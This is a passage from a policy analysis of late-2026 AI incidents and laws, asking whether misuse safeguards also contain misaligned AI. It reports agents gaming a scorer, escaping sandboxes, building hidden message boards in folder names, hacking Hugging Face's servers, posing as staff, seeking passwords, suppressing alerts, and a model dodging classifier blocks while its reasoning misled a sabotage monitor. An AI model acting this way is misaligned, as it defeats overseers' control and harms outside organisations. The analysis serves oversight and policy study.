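| Cyber classifiers, shown only the actions | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Classifier for dangerous actions by agents | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Later review for sabotage and recklessness | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged | Flagged, but probably only because the model described the harm |

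The cyber classifiers, a safeguard against misuse, did best. They would have stopped all three attacks, in many cases before the model had reached the public internet, because one flagged turn is enough to end a session. This makes sense, because a classifier can recognise hacking whether a criminal ordered it or the model started it unprompted. The review for sabotage almost entirely missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, and the reviewing system treated this as true. With the reasoning removed, the system flagged about 50% of the actions.

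There are several reasons not to generalise from this. Anthropic was testing its own product, on three recorded incidents. The test was also easy for the cyber classifiers, because the instructions already described an offensive hacking exercise. When Anthropic included those instructions, the classifiers triggered almost at once, before the model had done anything wrong. If a misaligned model were assigned ordinary office work, its instructions would provide no such warning.

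A recorded agent also can't respond to being stopped. When Anthropic let Mythos 5 continue after the agent classifier blocked an action, it often tried to get around the block. Its attempts were simple and the classifier usually caught them, but a more capable system might do better. Ending the session, as the cyber classifiers do, gives an agent less opportunity to try.

Some misaligned behaviour, such as quietly sabotaging a safety test, does not look like hacking or like a question about pathogens, so classifiers that detect those might miss it.

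Classifiers also help only when they are switched on. Anthropic does not use its cyber classifiers in hacking evaluations because they would interrupt too much legitimate work, and a government laboratory that wanted its models to find weaknesses in networks would have the same reason to switch them off. Officials who took over AI companies to prevent misuse might therefore remove a safeguard against misalignment from the most capable models.

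Anthropic's replays are the most direct evidence here that a misuse safeguard can stop a misaligned agent. A better experiment would run the same agents on the same tasks with the classifiers on and off, and include tasks unrelated to hacking. If the classifiers stopped only the hacking, a government would know it needed other safeguards against other kinds of misaligned behaviour.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

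Developers can also try to prevent misuse by leaving dangerous information out of a model's training data. This has an advantage over training the model to refuse, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals but would have to teach the model the missing information.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words), while earlier safeguards had usually failed after a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. AISI, which took part in the study, says that filtering can be more than ten times as effective against such tampering as defences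 added after training.

These models were far smaller than frontier systems, and even they could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering may also work less well for models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was effective in open-weight protein models but that its effects might not survive further training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that in practice filtering slows or deters attackers but does not stop them, because they can retrain an open model on public data. It adds that AI coding assistants can help them do this.

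*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering against people who tamper with a model, not against a model with goals of its own. A misaligned system that had never learned how to make a pathogen would find it harder to use one, so filtering could reduce the risks from both misuse and misalignment. The benefit would be smaller for an agent with internet access, which might look up what it needed. Filtering is also less promising for preventing hacking, because a model needs to understand security holes to repair them. In the AISI incident, the agent that tried to plant malicious code relied partly on its ability to write software and persuade people. Developers are unlikely to remove those skills from a model they hope to sell.

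## Incidents involving deliberate and unintended harm

People have used AI systems to spy, steal and extort, and AI agents have broken into organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The well-documented cases show where each system was running and what failed to stop it, so one can ask whether controls on malicious users would have helped. The table's last column is a judgement based on the published accounts.

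| Case | Who acted | Harm intended? | Where the system ran | Damage | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Yes | Public service | Attacks on about 30 organisations, some successful | Proof of who the customer was |
| Espionage, disclosed September 2026 | Group linked to the Russian state | Yes | Public service | More than 20 organisations targeted, 300,000 identity records stolen | Earlier detection |
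| Extortion, disclosed September 2026 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Yes | Public service, partly through stolen access | Over a terabyte of data taken from one company | Protection of customers' access keys |
| ARTEX attacks, since August 2026 | Various hackers | Yes | Attackers' own tools | Intrusions in many industries | Few controls reach open tools |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 700 OpenAI agents | No | Internal testing | Control of some servers, private code copied | Isolation, and a decision to stop |
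| Three organisations, disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic models | No | Testing | Unauthorised access | Correct network settings |
| Training escape, September 2026 | One OpenAI agent | No | Training | Contact with an outside chatbot | Automatic shutdown |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | About 40 agents, reportedly Google's Gemini | No | An outside company's experiment | Repeated probing of a live website | Confinement by the experimenters |

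### Spies and criminals

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service, which it described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group had persuaded Claude that the group was a cybersecurity firm testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

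This pretext works because breaking into a network is legitimate when its owner has asked for it, and a model can't easily check whether the owner has. Customer screening could have required proof that the firm existed and that its targets had agreed. That would have made the campaign harder, though an intelligence service can presumably set up a company with genuine papers.

Ordinary criminals were using the same models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation, North Korean job fraud and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that largely automated attacks had spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated.

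One of these attackers was a Russian-speaking group whose methods and targets pointed to Russian state espionage. It was mainly interested in Ukraine's government and companies that make parts for military drones. When a security product detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote the software until the product no longer recognised it. Defenders normally gain time by detecting a tool because the attacker has to build another, but this group had automated the rebuilding.

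Hackers whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion gang got round customer checks by stealing a victim's API key, a code that lets software use a model and bills the key's owner. They used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The key belonged to a legitimate customer, so even a thorough identity check would have approved the account. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes underground shops that resell such stolen access. In the worst thefts, criminals ran up charges of $1 million before anyone stopped them.

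Google's investigators also found a server on which AI agents, without human involvement, compared popular web software before and after security updates, worked out what each update had fixed, and attacked sites that had not installed it. The agents could use several companies' models as well as models running locally, which no company can withdraw. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that automates several stages of an attack. According to the FBI statement in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the tool lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once.

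None of these cases came close to the mass killing that motivates the imagined takeover. Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by the radio station WDBO, but an outsider can't tell how far that research would have got otherwise.

The attackers in Anthropic's latest report used its weaker models, except in one case where somebody tried to copy a stronger model's abilities. Anthropic says its strongest models have safeguards that greatly reduce their usefulness for hacking. These safeguards may explain why the report describes only one case involving a stronger model, but attackers may also have had less time with those models or been better at hiding their use of them.

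Several of the worst offenders worked for governments. Anthropic's cases also include state propaganda institutions and systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. A government that owned an AI company could shut out foreign spies by ending public access to its models, but no outside company would then monitor how the government's own spies and police used them.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

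In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while taking a test called ExploitGym. The test measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, isolated environments without internet access.

The behaviour had begun two months earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not download. It tried and failed to reach them through the server that supplied agents with software. Four days later, another agent with a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in the server to reach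 the internet, and around then an internal team at OpenAI saw some of this.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to discover that agents were using the server as a message board during ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took it offline, closed the known routes and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were back on the internet through another flaw. They had also built a new message board by writing messages in folder names.

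METR, a group that evaluates AI models, then sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

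Many of these agents had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove success. They then assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. As far as METR could tell, the program did not check how the codes were obtained, so the codes alone would have been enough.

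This account does not depend on an agent wanting to harm people or take over the world. OpenAI had trained the main model, which it never intended to release, to be persistent and to collaborate, and had sometimes accidentally rewarded cheating. In one training exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program, but it found a way to copy the original and received full credit. The same training could make an agent useful when a task was possible and lead it to break into systems when the task was impossible.

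Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with such tests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July.

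### Was OpenAI negligent?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach in November 2026. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the breach "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth before safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

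The decision to restart the tests is probably the strongest evidence of carelessness, because OpenAI's staff had learned two days earlier that its agents could take over a server meant to contain them. In its defence, OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, and it says the leaders responsible for security incidents did not understand the significance of the message board. But a reasonably careful developer might be expected to explain it to them. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the attack, whatever a court decides.

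People also disagree about whether this was mainly a failure of security or of alignment. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, a manager at the security firm Forescout draws the familiar lesson that instructions can't make up for a badly protected network. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

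Both views have some merit. Better isolation would have contained these agents, and a government worried about theft might pay for it. But it would have to block attacks from inside as well as outside, since this one began inside. Isolation also wouldn't change the training that produced the behaviour, and more capable agents may find flaws that remain in the improved defences.

OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the instructions it gives its commercial coding agent reduced the tendency to break into other systems by more than 99%. It also says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are OpenAI's own estimates of how it would have handled a case it already understands, and METR did not check them. The alerts in June and July went to people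 who could have stopped the tests, so another alert might not have been enough. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### Other unintended breaches

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Anthropic later replayed these incidents to test its safeguards. The causes differed from those at OpenAI. According to TechRadar's commentator, testers in some of the year's incidents had left a route to the internet open while telling the models that everything was a simulation. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) includes Meta among the companies whose agents escaped from tests that summer, but the evidence on that case is thin.

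OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, after strengthening its security. According to California's complaint, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. The complaint also alleges incidents involving Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation. These allegations also remain unproven.

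In October, about 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a mathematics test. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of the case, says the research company Trajectory Labs had asked the agents for official answers to problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. Some agents posed as Epoch staff or looked for administrators' passwords. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found the real site's address and returned to it. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

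An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November caused no damage but may matter more for policy. An agent wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects the cause was training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. If OpenAI is right, training against misuse by outsiders produced misaligned behaviour, which would make that training a conflicting safeguard.

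### What each control would have changed

| Case | Customer screening | Release approval | Stronger security | Government ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Russian espionage | Might have exposed false identities | Might have helped if testers tried similar pretexts | Little effect at the developer | Would help mainly by closing public access |
| Extortion with stolen keys | Little effect, since the account was genuine | Little effect | Would have helped at the key's owner | As above |
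| ARTEX and similar tools | No effect on models that attackers run themselves | Might limit future open models | Could protect the victims | Little effect on models already published |
| Hugging Face | None | None | Probably the best protection | Depends on how officials ran the tests |
| Anthropic's three breaches | None | None | Correct settings would have helped | As above |
| OpenAI's training escape | None | None | Might have contained the agent | As above |
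| Epoch AI | A safety research company would probably pass | Might have helped if testers tried impossible tasks | Better confinement would have helped | Would help mainly by closing outside access |

Release approval would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face incident because the main model was never going to be released. Approval might even lead to more hacking tests with the safeguards off, since an official deciding whether a model is safe to sell will want to know the most damage it could do. The approval office would need rules for conducting these tests as well as for judging the results.

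AISI is a government body with no customers, yet agents in its own hacking tests went beyond the exercise that same July. This shows that removing the profit motive is not enough to prevent such incidents, though a single case can't show that governments are as careless as companies. Government ownership would have helped at OpenAI only if the government had also made someone stop the tests in June.

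### Does unintended harm come before release?

Controls on malicious customers will miss most unintended harm if that harm tends to arise before release, when a model has no customers. The cases mostly fit this pattern. The Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three breaches and the September escape all happened while developers were training or testing models. The deliberate attacks came through public services, stolen access or tools that anyone could download.

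Unintended harm has mostly come from experiments in which somebody gave a persistent agent a hard or impossible task without adequate confinement. Such experiments can happen before or after a model's release, so release is not quite the right dividing line. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, is also a commercial product, and OpenAI was running it without the classifiers that customers get. The Gemini agents, if that is what they were, belonged to an outside company. The people who run such experiments usually have good intentions and would pass a background check.

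The pattern may also partly reflect where people look for incidents. Developers keep detailed logs of their tests, and an agent told to hack things is likely to misbehave in ways that resemble hacking. When an office worker's agent damages some records, the company may call it a software fault and tell nobody. Internal deployment also carries risk. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

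### Incidents that nobody announced

California says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. Outsiders also found activity that the companies had not announced. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Parekh's *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour.

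Even the independent investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, although METR says it disclosed every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some decisions about the text. It stands by its findings and has since called for deeper inquiries into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder says these inquiries could take weeks or months.

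Reports of deliberate misuse are also selective. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, and it says the cases it chose to describe "aren't typical misuse". The table includes no cases of insider misuse. Companies publish reports about customers who abuse their models, but an official or executive who abused one would have a strong reason to hide it.

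The number of incidents is therefore weak evidence of which risk is larger, and even a complete count would not give the probability of a catastrophe. If there have been 80 losses of control, each with the same independent chance p of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be (1 − p)^80, which is still 5% when p is about 3.7%. A record of 80 losses of control without a catastrophe is thus compatible with a negligible risk per incident, but can't comfortably rule out a risk of nearly 4%. At that rate, the next 80 would have a 95% chance of including a catastrophe. The real uncertainty is greater, because the next 80 will involve more capable models.

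## Laws and government practice in force

Most of the unintended breaches of 2026 happened during training or testing, so a rule that applies only once a model goes on sale would have come too late for them. Whether a law addresses accidental misaligned AGI therefore depends on when its duties begin, as well as on which developers and harms it covers.

In early December 2026, the United States still had no federal statute on frontier AI. The Trump administration had relied on executive orders, a voluntary agreement and, in one case, an export law. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed such laws.

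### Federal review and the suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up reviews of new frontier models before their public release. Developers take part voluntarily. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks, so misuse by outsiders was probably the main concern.

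The Commerce Department soon went further. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, instructing it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The suspension covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, identifies the legal basis as export controls, which normally govern what may leave the country.

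CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied, presumably because it could not quickly establish everyone's nationality. It restored access to Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, about 18 days later, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

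Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

That is a worry about misuse, and the order was suited to it. The published accounts don't suggest that the order stopped Anthropic's American engineers from using Mythos 5 internally or training its successor. But a foreign alignment researcher at the company would have lost access to the model she was studying. The order was therefore useless against misalignment at best, and it would have been a conflicting safeguard if it held up safety research for long.

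### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September, six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. They promised four layers of control. The first is monitoring models during training and deployment, to guard against cyber, biological and chemical threats and to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. The other three are an internal team that checks that this monitoring works, an independent auditor that checks it again, and a board committee that oversees both.

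The accord's text covers more than the June order because it applies to training and to a model that hacks without being told to, but the accord is voluntary. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions legislation only as something that may make sense "over time".

In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. At its first meeting, the group commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The third topic could include misalignment. Clayton said that the group was considering whether to require incident reports and that developers are responsible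 when their products hack websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the group has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This makes a vague promise partly checkable, because outsiders can ask whether each company has an auditor. It is much harder to check whether the auditor may read training logs or interrupt a run. An auditor who sees only the finished product would probably have missed the message boards that OpenAI's agents built during testing.

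### Bills before Congress

None of the following proposals was law in early December. Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare the three and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The table also includes two bills with narrower or more drastic aims.

| Bill | Point at which it mainly applies | Main power |
|---|---|---|
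| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Before release | The government must approve each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators test models, and the commerce secretary can block them |
| FRONTIER Act (Representatives Obernolte and Trahan) | Before internal use or release, with emergency powers over development | Developers assess risks under outside review; the government can halt a model in an emergency |
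| AI Kill Switch Act (Representatives Lieu and Moran) | After a developer offers a system to others | The Department of Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senator Sanders and Representative Casar) | During development | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence |

The MONITOR Act is a licensing scheme. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, even though the June order calls the reviews voluntary. Schiff has listed catastrophic misuse among the risks oversight should address. His *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) also warns of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". But approval before release would not by itself cover a model that its developer never meant to release, like the main model in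 the Hugging Face attack.

The FRONTIER Act's original text shows how one statute can cover both risks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A catastrophic risk under the bill is a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

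- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The first is mostly misuse and the other two are mostly misalignment. Large developers would have to publish a plan for dealing with all three, including how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. They would also have to plan for incidents such as a stolen model, a loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

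Two details weaken the bill. First, it accepts a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. A model with expected benefits of $500 billion and a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage would pass, because its expected loss is $100 billion. Second, the regulator could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the rules might not cover them.

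The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". That makes sense if the bill is meant to regulate companies. But if the government owned the laboratories, the definition might exclude much of the insider misuse that people fear from nationalisation, particularly if the government had made that misuse lawful.

Under the July bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. This power is unusually broad because it could stop a training run. It suits an emergency that somebody has noticed, such as agents spreading through other companies' servers. It would be less useful against a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave,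 because no catastrophe would look imminent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill left ordinary decisions about releasing dangerous models to their developers.

Trahan has been revising the bill without Obernolte, its original sponsor, who has not signed on to the changes. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The bill still has no binding federal safety standards.

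The SAFE AI draft would create such standards and put government evaluators inside the companies. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth would be a shared safeguard. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to worry about misalignment even when officials weren't monitoring them.

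However, most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. The emergency powers would come almost at once. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the routine tests would begin in the second half of 2028. (Senator Mark Warner has used the name SAFE AI Act for a separate proposal.)

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by that attack and by the suspension of Fable 5, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies only to systems offered to third parties and only to incidents outside structured testing. It therefore appears to exclude the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test and mainly involved an unreleased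 model.

A bill from Sanders and Casar would go much further, pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety requirements and permanently banning superintelligence. Companies that violated it could be broken up and their executives imprisoned for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Crowell & Moring list three of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, which are the abilities to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban might already cover models that have taken over AISI's simulated company network, but if a system had to meet them all, a developer could get dangerously close to superintelligence before the ban applied.

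A ban on capability would reduce the risks of both misuse and accidental misalignment. Critics usually object that other countries would keep developing the banned AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that a pause is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar replied that AI too powerful for people to control has to be illegal.

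Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everybody votes, so a bill he opposed would need around 30 Republican representatives and at least 11 Republican senators.

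### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have prohibited companies from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would also have created a state agency to oversee them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, though he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

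He signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same terms as the later FRONTIER bill, including weapons, crimes a model commits without human supervision, and a model's evasion of control. Both exempt the federal government's lawful activity.

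SB 53 also applies before release. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally evades the company's oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and their reports may be the only way for outsiders to learn that a summary is misleading.

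The law does not let California block a training run or a release. A company could go ahead if it described a serious risk accurately and then followed its own published plan. The law also counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it under a different heading, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER bill dropped the injury requirement, which makes it considerably more useful for catching early signs of misalignment.

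New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that in December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with the language of California's SB 53. The final law largely follows California's approach, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

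Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Illinois also requires safety audits. As with licensing, whether an audit helps prevent misalignment depends on what the auditor has to check. California has since passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors, which should at least reduce the risk of hiring an incompetent one.

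The July version of the FRONTIER bill would have replaced much of this state legislation. None of the three main federal bills would now override stronger state laws, so a state could still add a rule on internal deployment if Congress left one out.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can fine a provider that fails to do so up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

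A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. It lists four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under loss of control, the code mentions misalignment, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in goals. No American law in force describes loss of control in as much detail.

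Signatories also agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must report a serious security breach within five days, even if the model caused it by copying out its own weights. These European rules, designed partly to stop thieves and terrorists, also require companies to look for misalignment, but only because their drafters listed it separately.

The Act's coverage of internal deployment is less certain. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely internally, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A model that helps to train next year's commercial product could arguably count as essential to that product or as a research tool. That classification would decide whether the Act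 covers some of the most capable models in the world.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European government that took over a laboratory for national security reasons might exempt the laboratory's systems from the Act.

### Models in use before release

Developers will use their most advanced AI systems internally before anybody else can. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, argued that this stage was almost ungoverned. They were especially worried about a misalignment catastrophe, in which a misaligned system takes part in AI research and leads to a loss of control, and about insider misuse, in which a company quietly uses its internal systems to gain power that nobody outside can check.

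A developer might finish training a model in January, use it for research from February and apply for permission to release it in July. During those months, the model might write some of the code for training its successor and mark some of the tests. If it had unintended goals, it could weaken a test or leave a flaw in the monitoring software. The licensing office would not examine the model until July, and by then the damage might already have reached its successor.

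Approval before release might even make this worse. If the office takes three months to decide and the developer may keep using the model, insiders have it to themselves for three more months. They have a better tool for building the next model, but outside researchers have had no chance to find the tool's faults. This would be a conflicting safeguard, although the delay would also give a careful company more time to test. The solution is to start the examination before internal deployment, as the SAFE AI draft would.

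Outside AI, American laboratories must already register before they possess certain dangerous pathogens, even if they never sell anything. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for more examination of AI models before internal deployment as well as before release. In November, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments before companies train an advanced model or deploy it internally. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors.

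The main practical difficulty is deciding when internal deployment begins. Engineers run a model constantly while training it, so a rule requiring approval for every run would stop ordinary work. A workable rule might apply when the model first gets access to the company's code, or when it can act for hours without supervision. Evaluators would still have to keep monitoring the model after that, since it can change a lot with further training.

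Binding rules in California and Europe already cover some of the stages before release, while in Washington most of the comparable rules are still proposals:

| Stage | Misuse: California and the EU | Misalignment: California and the EU | Main proposals in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Security against theft of weights; risk assessment under the EU code | Assessment of loss of control under the EU code | Emergency halts (FRONTIER); limits on growth in capabilities (SAFE AI); a general pause (Sanders–Casar) |
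| Internal deployment | Reports on the risks of internal use in California; uncertain in the EU | The same reports, which include models that get round oversight; uncertain in the EU | Government tests beforehand (SAFE AI); the developer's own review (FRONTIER) |
| Release | Published risk assessments; evaluation and mitigation in the EU | The same | Approval (MONITOR); government standards (SAFE AI) |
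| After release | Incident reports | Incident reports, but California requires injury for a loss of control | Shutdown orders (Kill Switch); liability for unintended actions (SAFE AI) |

### Enforcement

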